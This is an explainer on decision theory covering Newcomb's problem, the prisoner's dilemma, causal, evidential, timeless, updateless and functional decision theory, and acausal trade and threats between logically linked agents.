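# Acausal Trade and Threats Between Agents Whose Decisions Are Logically Linked

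## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and influence without causation

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that cannot affect or contact each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and starts from a puzzle about two reasoners in sealed rooms. They have identical memories, goals and habits of thought, and they receive the same problem at the same moment. No signal passes between the rooms, but both reasoners will reach the same conclusion. The puzzle is whether the first reasoner, while deliberating, should treat the second's choice as depending on her own.

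It is easy to argue that the answer is no, since nothing she does in her room causes anything to happen in the other. But she also knows that she and her counterpart cannot choose differently. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a traveller who presses his hand against what looks like a gigantic mirror and feels flesh. The flesh belongs to a left-right reversed double who moves exactly as he does, and the traveller wonders whether he has twice the power he thought he had.

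People who answer yes can go on to ask whether agents who are not copies, perhaps in different galaxies, could bargain with or threaten each other without communicating. Those who answer no tend to think that anyone who believes in such bargains is mistaking evidence for influence. Philosophers developed both answers while working on two older problems, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

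### The prisoner's dilemma, and the same game against a copy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied games of this kind in 1950 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. In a version with money in place of prison, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect, and each wants only to get as much money as possible for herself.

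| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | $10 each | $0 for her, $15 for the other |
| **She defects** | $15 for her, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Defecting earns her $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Defection therefore pays more whatever the other player does, and decision theorists say that it *dominates* cooperation. But the same argument holds for both players, so two people who follow it leave with $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

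The essay *Can you control the past* describes a case in which the other player is an exact copy. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself and doesn't care about its copies. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away and give both exactly the same inputs. Either both cooperate or both defect, so the outcomes in which one player gets $15 and the other gets nothing never happen. The dominance argument compares $15 with $10 and $1 with $0, but neither player will ever receive $15 or $0.

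Both copies' choices follow from the output of a single computation on a single input. No physical process runs from one choice to the other, so if causal influence requires such a process, the link between them is not causal. Events that follow from the output of the same computation, or of related ones, depend on each other *logically*, and the debate about acausal trade is largely about how much weight an agent should give to this dependence.

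### Newcomb's problem

The second problem replaces the copy with a predictor. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Before she chooses, a being with an excellent record of predicting such choices, including those of people much like her, predicts what she will do and fixes the contents of the opaque box. It puts the million in if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to take both.

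| | It predicted one box | It predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **She takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **She takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either column, so it dominates. But nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million. Philosophers have never agreed on which choice is right. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

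The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves the $1,000 alone. On Lewis's account, a Newcomb problem requires only that the million depend on some process that could serve to predict the agent's choice and that she cannot affect. The prediction can happen at any time, and nobody has to think of it as a prediction. The best such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner also counts as a replica, though usually a poor one.

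### Causal and evidential decision theory

Decision theorists compare acts by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The two main theories differ only in which probabilities they use. In the notation below, *u*(*x*) is the value of outcome *x*, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(*a*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · P(*x* | *a*)

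Causal decision theory (CDT): EU(*a*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · P(*x* | do(*a*))

P(*x* | *a*) is the conditional probability of *x* given that the agent does *a*. P(*x* | do(*a*)) is the probability of *x* if she brings *a* about, counting only *a*'s causal effects. An evidential agent therefore picks the act she would most like to learn she had done, and a causal agent picks the act with the best effects.

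Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, and that value is proportional to money. For the evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. The causal agent assigns some probability *q* to the million already being in the box, and *q* is the same for both acts because her act cannot alter the contents. For her, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both whatever *q* is.

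Against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, the evidential agent calculates that cooperating is worth $10 and defecting $1, so she cooperates. The causal agent again starts from a fixed probability *q*, this time that the copy cooperates. For her, cooperating is worth 10*q* dollars and defecting is worth 15*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 14*q* dollars. Defecting is worth 1 + 4*q* dollars more, which is between $1 and $5, so she defects. Her copy does too, and each gets $1.

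Evidential decision theory can recommend cooperating even when the two players are not perfectly alike. If they choose alike with probability *r*, whichever act one of them picks, then cooperating is worth 10*r* to her and defecting is worth 15 − 14*r*, so cooperating is better once *r* exceeds 0.625. In Newcomb's problem the threshold is far lower because one prize is so much larger than the other. Lewis calculated that evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices once the predictor's estimated reliability exceeds 0.5005. Whether a link matters therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how alike the two minds are.

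### Causal graphs, interventions and common causes

The "do" in the causal rule comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose formalism also supplies the diagrams that later arguments about acausal trade rely on. A *causal graph* is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains Pearl's method with a sidewalk. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The graph lets anyone who accepts it compute the probability of any complete state of affairs by multiplying one factor per variable:

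P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

A person who sees a wet sidewalk should think rain more likely, unless they wet it themselves with a bucket. To distinguish the two cases, Pearl treats the bucket as an *intervention*. He deletes every arrow that leads into "wet", drops the factor P(wet | rain, sprinkler) from the product, and fixes the value at "wet". This can change the probabilities of everything downstream of the sidewalk, but not those of the season or the rain.

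The distinction matters most when two things go together because a third thing, a *common cause*, produces both. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects a little. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of gum-chewers and 99% of abstainers die of an abscess. Among everyone else, the rates are 8% and 11%. If half the population carries the gene, and carriers make up 90% of gum-chewers and 10% of abstainers, then about 81% of chewers die against about 20% of abstainers, and a naive evidential agent will avoid gum. The causal agent cuts the arrow from gene to gum, so her chance of carrying the gene stays at one half whether or not she chews. She calculates a risk of 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she abstains, so she chews, and most people agree with her in this case.

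The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with an argument known as the tickle defence. An agent who feels the urge to chew already has the evidence that she carries the bad genes. Once she takes the urge into account, chewing is no further evidence about her genes, so only its benefit matters. This gives EDT the right answer in the gum case, but Eells later developed the argument further, and Yudkowsky notes that under the later version an evidential agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who wants to chew the gum but take only one box needs another way to distinguish the two cases.

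On the standard graph they look the same. The agent's state of mind early in the morning has an arrow to the prediction, and so to the contents of the box, and another arrow to her act an hour later. An evidential agent reasons from the act up to the state of mind and down again to the box. A causal agent severs the arrow into her act, which blocks that route. The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has this shape as well, with the shared design and shared inputs as the common cause of both choices. (Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's own proposal, keeps graphs and interventions but adds a variable for the computation behind the choice.)

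Yudkowsky offers a reason to doubt that Newcomb's problem and the gum problem are fully alike. If a causal agent could bind herself before the predictor examined her, she would commit to taking only one box, because at that stage her commitment would *cause* the million to appear. She would not bind herself to give up gum, because the gene, unlike the predictor, does not respond to how she decides.

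Causal decision theorists accept the point about binding but deny that it settles whether taking one box is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still hold that the act itself is irrational. On their view, Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality, so the wealth of one-boxers is not evidence that they chose rationally. They hold this even if the predictor is perfectly accurate, because an agent who takes one box and finds the million would still have been $1,000 richer with both. Lewis likewise held that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is rational, however alike the two partners are and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

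This is hard to refute but unsatisfying. The claim that she "would have been richer" assumes that the prediction would have stayed the same had she chosen differently. But if the predictor worked by running a replica of her, it seems the replica would have chosen differently too. The whole subject depends on whether an agent should hold the prediction fixed when she deliberates or suppose that it varies with her choice.

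### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known early statement of the idea that similar reasoners should expect each other to choose similarly. He called the idea *superrationality* and illustrated it with an analogy that is still used. His magazine column on it, first published in June 1983 and reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), also reported the results of a game he had set for twenty friends. Before him, Nozick had discussed a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and in 1979 Lewis cited the philosopher Lawrence Davis for the view that two rational partners should cooperate because they are alike.

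Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States divide 507 by 13, and both get 39. Neither influences the other. Their answers match because arithmetic works the same everywhere. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning determines what to do in the prisoner's dilemma, it determines the same choice for every ideal reasoner in that position, just as arithmetic determines the same answer for both children. So either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect. Each can then ask which of those two outcomes is better for her. With the payoffs above, she does better if everyone cooperates and gets $10.

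Hofstadter insisted that this involves no odd form of causation. He imagined the other players' answers already on the table in sealed envelopes. If a player first leans towards defecting and then changes her mind, she changes her belief about what the envelopes contain, not the letters inside them, just as a child who corrects a slip from 49 to 39 revises her guess about what the other children wrote. Besides ability on each side, the argument requires every player to rely on the others to be rational, and to rely on them to rely on everyone else in turn. Hofstadter built this into his definition of superrational thinkers, who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

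A causal decision theorist can accept the arithmetic and agree that ideal reasoners will all reach the same answer, but still hold that the answer is to defect, because defection dominates for each of them. Their reaching the same answer rules out the mixed outcomes, but it doesn't follow that a reasoner may pick whichever remaining outcome she prefers. Hofstadter himself admitted that "take your pick" was a misleading way to put it, since the players work out an answer rather than select one. His argument needs the further premise that a reasoner may treat her own conclusion as standing for everybody's. EDT and timeless decision theory supply different versions of that premise.

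Superrational players follow the same procedure, but that procedure can lead them to act differently. In another of Hofstadter's games, twenty people each receive an offer of a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one of them claims it. The superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim the money only if one particular face comes up. This gives a chance of somewhat more than a third that exactly one person claims.

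### Acausal trade and acausal threats

Superrationality applies to people in the same position who reason alike. Acausal trade extends it to agents who may differ in nature and in what they want. The entry on acausal trade at LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this theory developed, defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. Under this definition, the agents may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists.

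An everyday case can approximate acausal trade. Two cousins who grew up together have quarrelled and lost touch for good. Each lives in the town where the other's mother is buried. Each wants her own mother's grave looked after, but neither can travel or write. The first cousin reasons that the second, who had the same upbringing and faces the same problem, is probably thinking along the same lines. If she decides that tending the grave is not worth the trouble, her cousin will probably reach the same conclusion. So she tends her aunt's grave, and her cousin does the same. Neither will ever find out whether the other kept her side, but each gets what she wanted, because she wanted the grave looked after whether or not she knew about it.

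One cousin could try to cheat by staying at home while the other does her part. The usual answer to this worry, which the LessWrong entry also gives, is that a partner who can predict an agent well enough to trade with her can also predict that she will cheat, and so will not do her own part. This assumes a good deal of predictive skill, so it works much better for two programs that can inspect each other's code than for two elderly cousins relying on forty-year-old memories.

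An acausal threat, also called acausal blackmail or extortion, reaches the target only through the target's own reasoning about what the threatener would do. For example, a woman might resolve to smash her aunt's headstone unless she judges that her cousin, the aunt's daughter, is tending the grave of the woman's own mother. She sends no message, but her cousin remembers her well, works out what she would do, and starts weeding the grave out of fear.

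A cousin who declines the trade gets an untended grave, just as she would have if the other had never thought of her, whereas a cousin who defies the threat gets a broken headstone and ends up worse off than if she had been ignored. The trader has to put in effort when the deal goes through, by tending a grave. The threatener has to put in effort, and perhaps feels remorse, when the deal fails, because she must then carry out an act she had no reason to want except to influence her cousin.

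The line between an offer and a threat depends on a baseline, though, and people can dispute the baseline. If a woman has tended her aunt's grave for twenty years out of habit and now resolves to stop unless she can expect the same from her cousin in return, she might call this an offer to continue, and her cousin might well call it a threat.

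## The timeless view: one computation decides for every agent that runs it

Timeless decision theory (TDT) offers a basis for the premise missing from Hofstadter's argument, that one reasoner's conclusion can stand for everybody's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the theory in a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and developed it in the long paper *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). The post gives the rule as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and extends it to every other place where something runs the same computation. An agent who follows the rule treats herself as deciding for her copies and any simulation of her, as well as for herself.

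### Two calculators and a missing node

Yudkowsky's argument starts from two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to compute 123 × 456. Suppose an engineer on Earth examined every transistor in both before launch and was convinced they would multiply correctly, but never worked out the product herself. When she learns that the Mars display reads 56,088, she knows that the Venus display reads the same, and she could know this before light had time to travel between the two planets.

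A standard causal graph cannot represent this. In such a graph, two events that do not affect each other are correlated only if they share a common cause. A reasoner who already knows the state of every common cause should therefore learn nothing about one event from the other. In Yudkowsky's contrasting case, a clerk on Earth copies a letter and sends one copy to Mars and one to Venus, in separate envelopes. Someone who has not read the letter can open the Mars envelope and learn what the Venus envelope contains, but someone who read the letter before the clerk copied it learns nothing new, because she already knew the one thing that the envelopes share.

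The engineer is like the person who read the letter. She has observed everything physical that the calculators share, yet she can still learn about the Venus display from the Mars display. For the rules of causal graphs to hold, the displays must have another common parent that she has not observed. The obvious candidate is the result of 123 × 456, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it, with an arrow to each display.

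Leaving the node out leads to bad bets. In the longer paper, the calculators are in Mongolia and on Neptune, about to multiply 678 by 987, and a reliable source has told a bettor that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She considers them equally likely. Without a node for the product, the displays are independent in her graph, which implies a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. A ticket that pays $100 in that event would then be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that she would not pay even ten cents for it.

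Yudkowsky argues that it makes sense to assign a probability to a value of 678 × 987, although some statisticians would object that the number is fixed. A die roll that somebody has already written down and sealed in an envelope is just as fixed, and a person who has to bet on either must weigh the possibilities somehow. In both cases, the probability describes the bettor's ignorance. The new node belongs in the graph because ignorance about arithmetic follows the same rules as ignorance about physical causes. If two calculators show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third shows 56,086, we conclude that the third has a fault, much as we would if one thermometer disagreed with two others. Including the node doesn't commit anyone to the view that numbers physically act on the world.

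### From the diagram to a decision rule

So far the argument concerns only prediction. TDT also treats a decision as the output of a computation, namely a way of reasoning applied to particular beliefs, goals and options. Yudkowsky distinguishes computations from algorithms. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its answer depends on the inputs, whereas 123 × 456 is a computation and has the same answer wherever anyone works it out. Like the engineer, an agent who is still deliberating may know exactly how she reasons without knowing what she will conclude.

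A causal graph that includes a node for the output of the agent's own reasoning is what Yudkowsky calls a *timeless decision diagram*. The core of the decision procedure has four steps:

1. Add a node for the output of the computation that is now deciding, with arrows to everything that depends on it: the agent's own act, the acts of any copies, and the predictions of anyone who models her.
2. Condition on the known starting state of that computation, including the agent's goals and beliefs.
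3. For each available option, intervene on the node to set its value to that option, and recompute everything downstream.
4. Calculate the expected utility of each resulting scenario, and return the option with the highest.

Put as a formula, in notation slightly different from Yudkowsky's own, TDT chooses the *a* that maximises

Σ *u*(*x*) · P(C = *a* □→ *x* | K)

The symbols *a*, *x* and *u*(*x*) mean the same as in the formulas for EDT and CDT. C stands for "this computation", meaning the one evaluating the formula. C = *a* □→ *x* means "if C yielded *a*, then *x* would result". The box-arrow marks a counterfactual, which the agent computes by intervening on the graph. K is what the agent knows about the rest of the universe. The formula refers to the computation it is part of, but this is harmless because a program can contain a variable for its own output while that variable's value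 is still unknown.

When comparing options, a CDT agent imagines changing her physical act, while a TDT agent imagines changing the output of the reasoning that produces it. The TDT agent therefore also imagines changes in everything else that depends on that output, including acts elsewhere and predictions made long ago.

The second and third steps protect her from false conclusions about herself. Yudkowsky's post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) discusses a trap that Gary Drescher had described. An agent can choose option 6, worth 6, or option 7, worth 7. She considers option 6 and reasons that she always maximises value and could have had 7, so if she chooses option 6, it must be worth at least 7. The inference is valid, but its conclusion is false. The intervention blocks this inference by cutting the arrows into the output, so she can't reason backwards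 from her choice to what would have led to it. Conditioning on the starting state serves the same purpose as Eells's tickle defence, since her cravings are part of that state.

### The copy, the predictor and the gene

In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the new node has an arrow to each player's act. Setting it to "cooperate" gives the agent $10 and setting it to "defect" gives her $1, so she cooperates.

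For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky describes a predictor that could in principle exist. Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy him exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recording saying they have already filled or emptied the opaque box, and see which boxes it takes. They then fill the real Andy's opaque box if the copy took only that box, and empty it if the copy took both. At 8 a.m. Andy hears the same recording and chooses. His choice and the copy's both descend from one node. Setting the node to "one box" gives Andy $1,000,000, and setting it to "both boxes" gives him $1,000, so he takes only the opaque box.

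Yudkowsky contrasts Andy with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand such games. Whenever Bob sees another player take only the opaque box, he correctly infers that it contains the million. When his own turn comes, he switches to a graph in which the choice and the contents are independent. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case. The switch can also cost him money. Suppose the box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob, still undecided, puts the chance that it is full now at 63%. A third button takes both boxes and bets $100 at five to one that the opaque box is full. Bob presses it, misses the million and loses the $100. A causal agent can avoid the bet only if he knows his decision before he makes it.

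In *Functional Decision Theory*, which presents the successor to TDT, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through the case of a predictor who is right 99% of the time. They get the same figures as the evidential agent, so taking one box is still far better. They also address the objection that an agent who knows she reasons this way can be almost sure she will take one box, and therefore almost sure the million is there, so she should take both. They answer that when she imagines taking both, she has to imagine her reasoning coming out differently, and in that scenario the predictor has probably left the box empty.

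The gum problem and Newcomb's problem look the same on the standard causal graph but differ on the timeless diagram. The gene may affect how a person reasons, but the output of that reasoning has no effect on who carries the gene. If everyone who reasons as the agent does gave up gum, the same people would carry the gene, and more of them would develop abscesses. TDT therefore recommends chewing the gum, and it also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Neither CDT nor the standard form of EDT can recommend both.

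The calculator example alone does not establish the timeless rule for decisions because, as Yudkowsky says, someone can use timeless diagrams for prediction without adopting that rule. A causal decision theorist could accept the extra node, use it to predict what her copy will do, and still intervene on her own physical act when she deliberates. Yudkowsky objects that she would then be imagining a world in which one computation has two different outputs, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 equals one number in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

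Yudkowsky admits that the timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds. Her computation has only one output, so all her other options were impossible from the start. But she does not yet know which ones are impossible, whereas the causal agent can see the contradiction while he is imagining it. This difference is real but perhaps not decisive, and critics dispute whether claims about what would follow from an impossible output mean anything.

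Yudkowsky also argues that only the timeless agent can test her predictions in the obvious way. If she takes both boxes once, out of curiosity, she finds the $1,000 that she expected. If a causal agent likewise takes only the box he expects to be empty, he finds a million dollars in it. In the causal theorist's preferred test, an outside force that the predictor did not foresee presses the "one box" button for the causal agent, and he gets nothing. Each test gives the result its proponents expect, so the results cannot show which test is right. Yudkowsky's test does have the advantage of matching the situation of an agent who is deliberating, whose choice is never made by an unforeseen outside force.

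### A trade between agents who want different things

The copy and predictor cases each involve a single set of goals, but a trade needs two. In a simple example, a stargazer and a gardener live in regions of the universe so far apart that nothing can ever pass between them. The stargazer wants as many working telescopes as possible, wherever they are, but she lives on rich soil under permanent cloud. The gardener wants as many fruit trees as possible, wherever they are, but he lives in a desert under clear skies.

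Each has one spare field. If the stargazer builds a telescope in hers, it sees little through the cloud and is worth 1 to her. If she plants fruit trees there, they flourish and are worth 3 to the gardener. His position mirrors hers: trees in his desert are worth 1 to him, and a telescope there is worth 3 to her. So giving costs 1 and receiving is worth 3. Compared with the situation in which each uses the field for their own purposes, the possible results are:

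| | Gardener gives | Gardener keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Stargazer gives** | 2 for each | −1 for her, 3 for him |
| **Stargazer keeps** | 3 for her, −1 for him | 0 for each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, where keeping corresponds to defecting. Neither agent needs to compare telescopes with trees, because each counts only what it wants.

The stargazer and the gardener can be running the same computation even though she is asking whether to plant trees and he is asking whether to build a telescope. Yudkowsky deals with a similar difficulty in the gum problem, where Mary asks what Mary should do and Norman asks what Norman should do. If each of them replaces the name with "I", they are asking the same question. The stargazer and the gardener can likewise both ask: "I can give up something worth 1 to me and so provide something worth 3 to an agent in the mirror-image position. Should I?"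 We assume that they settle this question by the same computation, so their decisions depend on each other fully.

The stargazer then compares two scenarios. If the computation yields "give", she plants trees, he builds a telescope, and she is 2 better off than without the trade. If it yields "keep", she gets 0. She therefore plants the trees, even if she doesn't care about trees or about him, and he reasons the same way and builds the telescope.

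Under TDT, the stargazer gives up her field only because the gardener's decision depends on the same output as hers. Suppose instead that he builds telescopes out of habit, regardless of anyone's reasoning. There is then no arrow from her computation to his act, so giving gets her 2, keeping gets her 3, and she keeps the field. If he never builds telescopes, giving gets her −1 and keeping gets her 0, so she again keeps it. Full dependence is a strong assumption about two minds with such different histories, and much of the dispute over acausal trade concerns what happens without it.

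### Why no signal passes

The stargazer can sound as if she claims to make things happen in a region she cannot reach. Her link to the gardener is easier to understand when compared with two more familiar links. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it displays.

Calculator's display → scribe's note

What the calculator shows causes what the scribe writes, so anyone who makes the calculator show a different number also makes the scribe write a different number. The letter that the clerk copied works differently.

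Mars envelope ← letter on Earth → Venus envelope

Changing the sheet in the Mars envelope does not change what is in the Venus envelope. Their contents are correlated only because of the letter, so someone who has read the letter learns nothing more about one envelope by opening the other. The diagram for the stargazer and the gardener has the same shape, with a computation in place of the letter.

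Stargazer's act ← output of the shared computation → gardener's act

In this diagram too, interfering with one agent's act does not affect the other's. If a passer-by stops the stargazer from planting after she has made up her mind, the gardener still builds his telescope. But unlike the link between the envelopes, this link remains even for somebody who knows the complete physical state of both agents. As long as they have not worked out where the agents' reasoning leads, they will still learn about one act from the other. The two agents need not have any common history. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that if we found a working calculator on the far side of the universe, we might suppose that aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, and we would still expect it to agree with ours.

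Timeless and causal theorists disagree about which part of this diagram represents the stargazer's choice as she deliberates. Causal theorists place her choice at the left-hand end, where changing it changes nothing on the right. Yudkowsky, who takes the timeless view, places it at the middle node because he thinks that deliberating is running the computation.

Neither view lets her send a message. To signal something, she would have to make her act depend on a fact the gardener does not know. Suppose she tries to warn him of a comet by keeping her field if she sees one coming and planting it if she does not. Her decision then depends on an input that his lacks, so she is no longer running the same computation on the same question, and his act stops following hers. He can learn nothing about her that he could not have worked out alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Fiona,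 an imaginary agent who follows their theory in Newcomb's problem. Fiona does not believe that her choice sends a physical signal to the prediction, or that information travels back in time.

The shared computation does not change the past either. Yudkowsky discusses a version of Newcomb's problem from the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, in which the second box is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a very large number. The player receives a million dollars if the number is prime, and the predictor has written a prime only if it expects her to take just that box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that no act of will can change the player's decision either, since that decision only ever has one value.

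On this account, change means that the same thing is one way at one time and another way later, as when an egg is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. Neither the number on the slip nor the final decision changes in this sense. Yudkowsky therefore proposes to say that a decision *determines* an outcome rather than changes it. A causal decision theorist will suspect that the new word hides the old problem, because "determines" usually suggests an effect. The word adds the claim that the outcome goes with the decision in every scenario that respects the link between them. The original dispute, over whether this is enough to give an agent a reason to act, remains.

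The theory is called timeless because the stargazer's calculation comes out the same even if the gardener lived a billion years ago and his telescope has long been standing. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* applies the idea to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. He is good at predicting whether people will pay, and nobody can enforce the payment. A causal or evidential agent would see no reason to pay once she was safely in the city, and the driver, foreseeing this, would leave her behind. A timeless agent pays, because she reasons that if her decision had been not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert.

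### What the updateless and functional theories changed

Under TDT, an agent takes what she knows about the rest of the universe as given, which sometimes loses her money. Wei Dai proposed a different treatment in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The algorithm considers every possible world it cares about, finds each place where it or something logically equivalent would run on that input, and picks the output that makes those worlds go best overall. It never reduces a world's probability because of what it has observed, and it ignores a world only if its answer to the present input makes no difference there.

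Dai's example is *counterfactual mugging*. An AI starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the money on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that first takes the result as given sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. Dai's algorithm still counts both worlds. If the predictor is perfect, paying leaves the AI with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, whereas refusing leaves it with $100 either way. The AI should pay even if the predictor is quite poor, as long as the chance of it predicting payment is more than one percentage point higher if the AI would pay than if it would refuse.

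The same reasoning makes more trades possible. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the stargazer or the gardener gets a spare field, and the stargazer gets it. If she takes this as given, she can gain nothing from him, so she keeps the field. But before the toss, the rule "give if you have the field" had an expected value of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1 for each of them, since giving the field loses 1 and receiving it gains 3. An updateless agent follows that rule even when she knows that she has the field and will lose by giving it away.

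Dai's original algorithm chose an output for one input at a time. UDT, as people now usually describe it, chooses a whole *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation. This matters when copies need to do different things. For example, two copies might be in rooms marked 1 and 2 and get paid only if they press different buttons. A copy that works out only what to do in its own room has no grounds for preferring either button until it knows what the other will do. If both copies choose a policy, they can settle on "left in room 1, right in room 2", provided that they both break the tie between this policy and its opposite in the same way.

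Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, restates these ideas in terms closer to academic decision theory. In place of a single computation it has a *decision function*, which takes the agent's beliefs and observations as inputs and returns an act. The agent chooses the *a* that maximises

E[*V* | do(FDT(P, G, *o*) = *a*)]

*V* is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. P is the agent's probability distribution, and *o* is what she has observed. G is a graph that shows how everything else depends on physical causes and the outputs of mathematical functions. As in TDT, she intervenes on the output of her reasoning. But when she observes something new, she intervenes on a different node, the one for what her function returns on the new input, and keeps the worlds in which she would have observed something else.

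The same reasoning applies to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona sees both boxes full and leaves the $1,000. She is choosing what her function returns for the input "full", and if it returned "take both", the million would probably have been missing. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and Fiona takes both boxes whenever the million is missing, this policy is worth $990,010 on average, against $11,000 for always taking both. Many people find it absurd to leave behind $1,000 that they can see. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the case has exactly the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, where the same people often think it rational to pay.

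Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*, and they count causal dependence as a special case. The scribe's note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Coincidence does not count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The formula above selects acts, but in a footnote they prefer a version that selects policies, as UDT does, because the difference matters in some multi-agent problems. They also apply FDT to blackmail.

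### The gaps that Yudkowsky listed

All these theories need a graph that shows which events depend on which computations, and none of them explains how to construct it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists the hard cases: computations that depend on other computations, computations whose results match only with some probability, and computations that reason about others in the abstract without simulating them exactly. People reason about other minds in this abstract way all the time, and almost any real predictor would have to do the same.

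A predictor can get the right answer without repeating the agent's steps. In a story that Yudkowsky retells, a teacher told the young mathematician Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and he saw that the answer was 5,050 without doing the additions. If a shortcut provably gives the same answer as the agent's own reasoning, a single node in the causal graph can represent both. If it is only very likely to give the same answer, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with a probability attached. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, and suspects that causal graphs are the wrong tool for representing uncertainty about mathematics. In the 2010 paper, he also postpones the full formal algorithm and does not say how to assign initial probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

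In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares still called working out subjunctive dependence from observation perhaps the largest open problem in their theory. Their defence is that people handle it fairly well in practice, since we often notice when somebody is predicting us and take account of it. Yudkowsky had earlier argued that causal decision theorists also use counterfactuals without explaining where they come from. That is a fair reply about Newcomb's problem, where we are told that the predictor is reliable, but a weaker one about a trade between strangers in separate regions, who are not told how their decisions depend on each other.

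Yudkowsky names two more gaps: how to order agents' moves when time does not settle the order, and how to choose conditional strategies against other conditional strategies. A commenter on the 2009 post gave an example in which you submit a program to play against programs that run TDT. Two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The TDT programs have read your program's code, but in each game they assign equal probability to facing your program or another TDT program.

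If you submit a CDT program, it will always defect. A TDT program then calculates that cooperating will earn it 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5, while defecting will earn it 1, because every opponent will defect too. It cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT program, everyone would have cooperated and it would have got 5. So even a TDT agent seems to have reason to submit a CDT program to act in her place.

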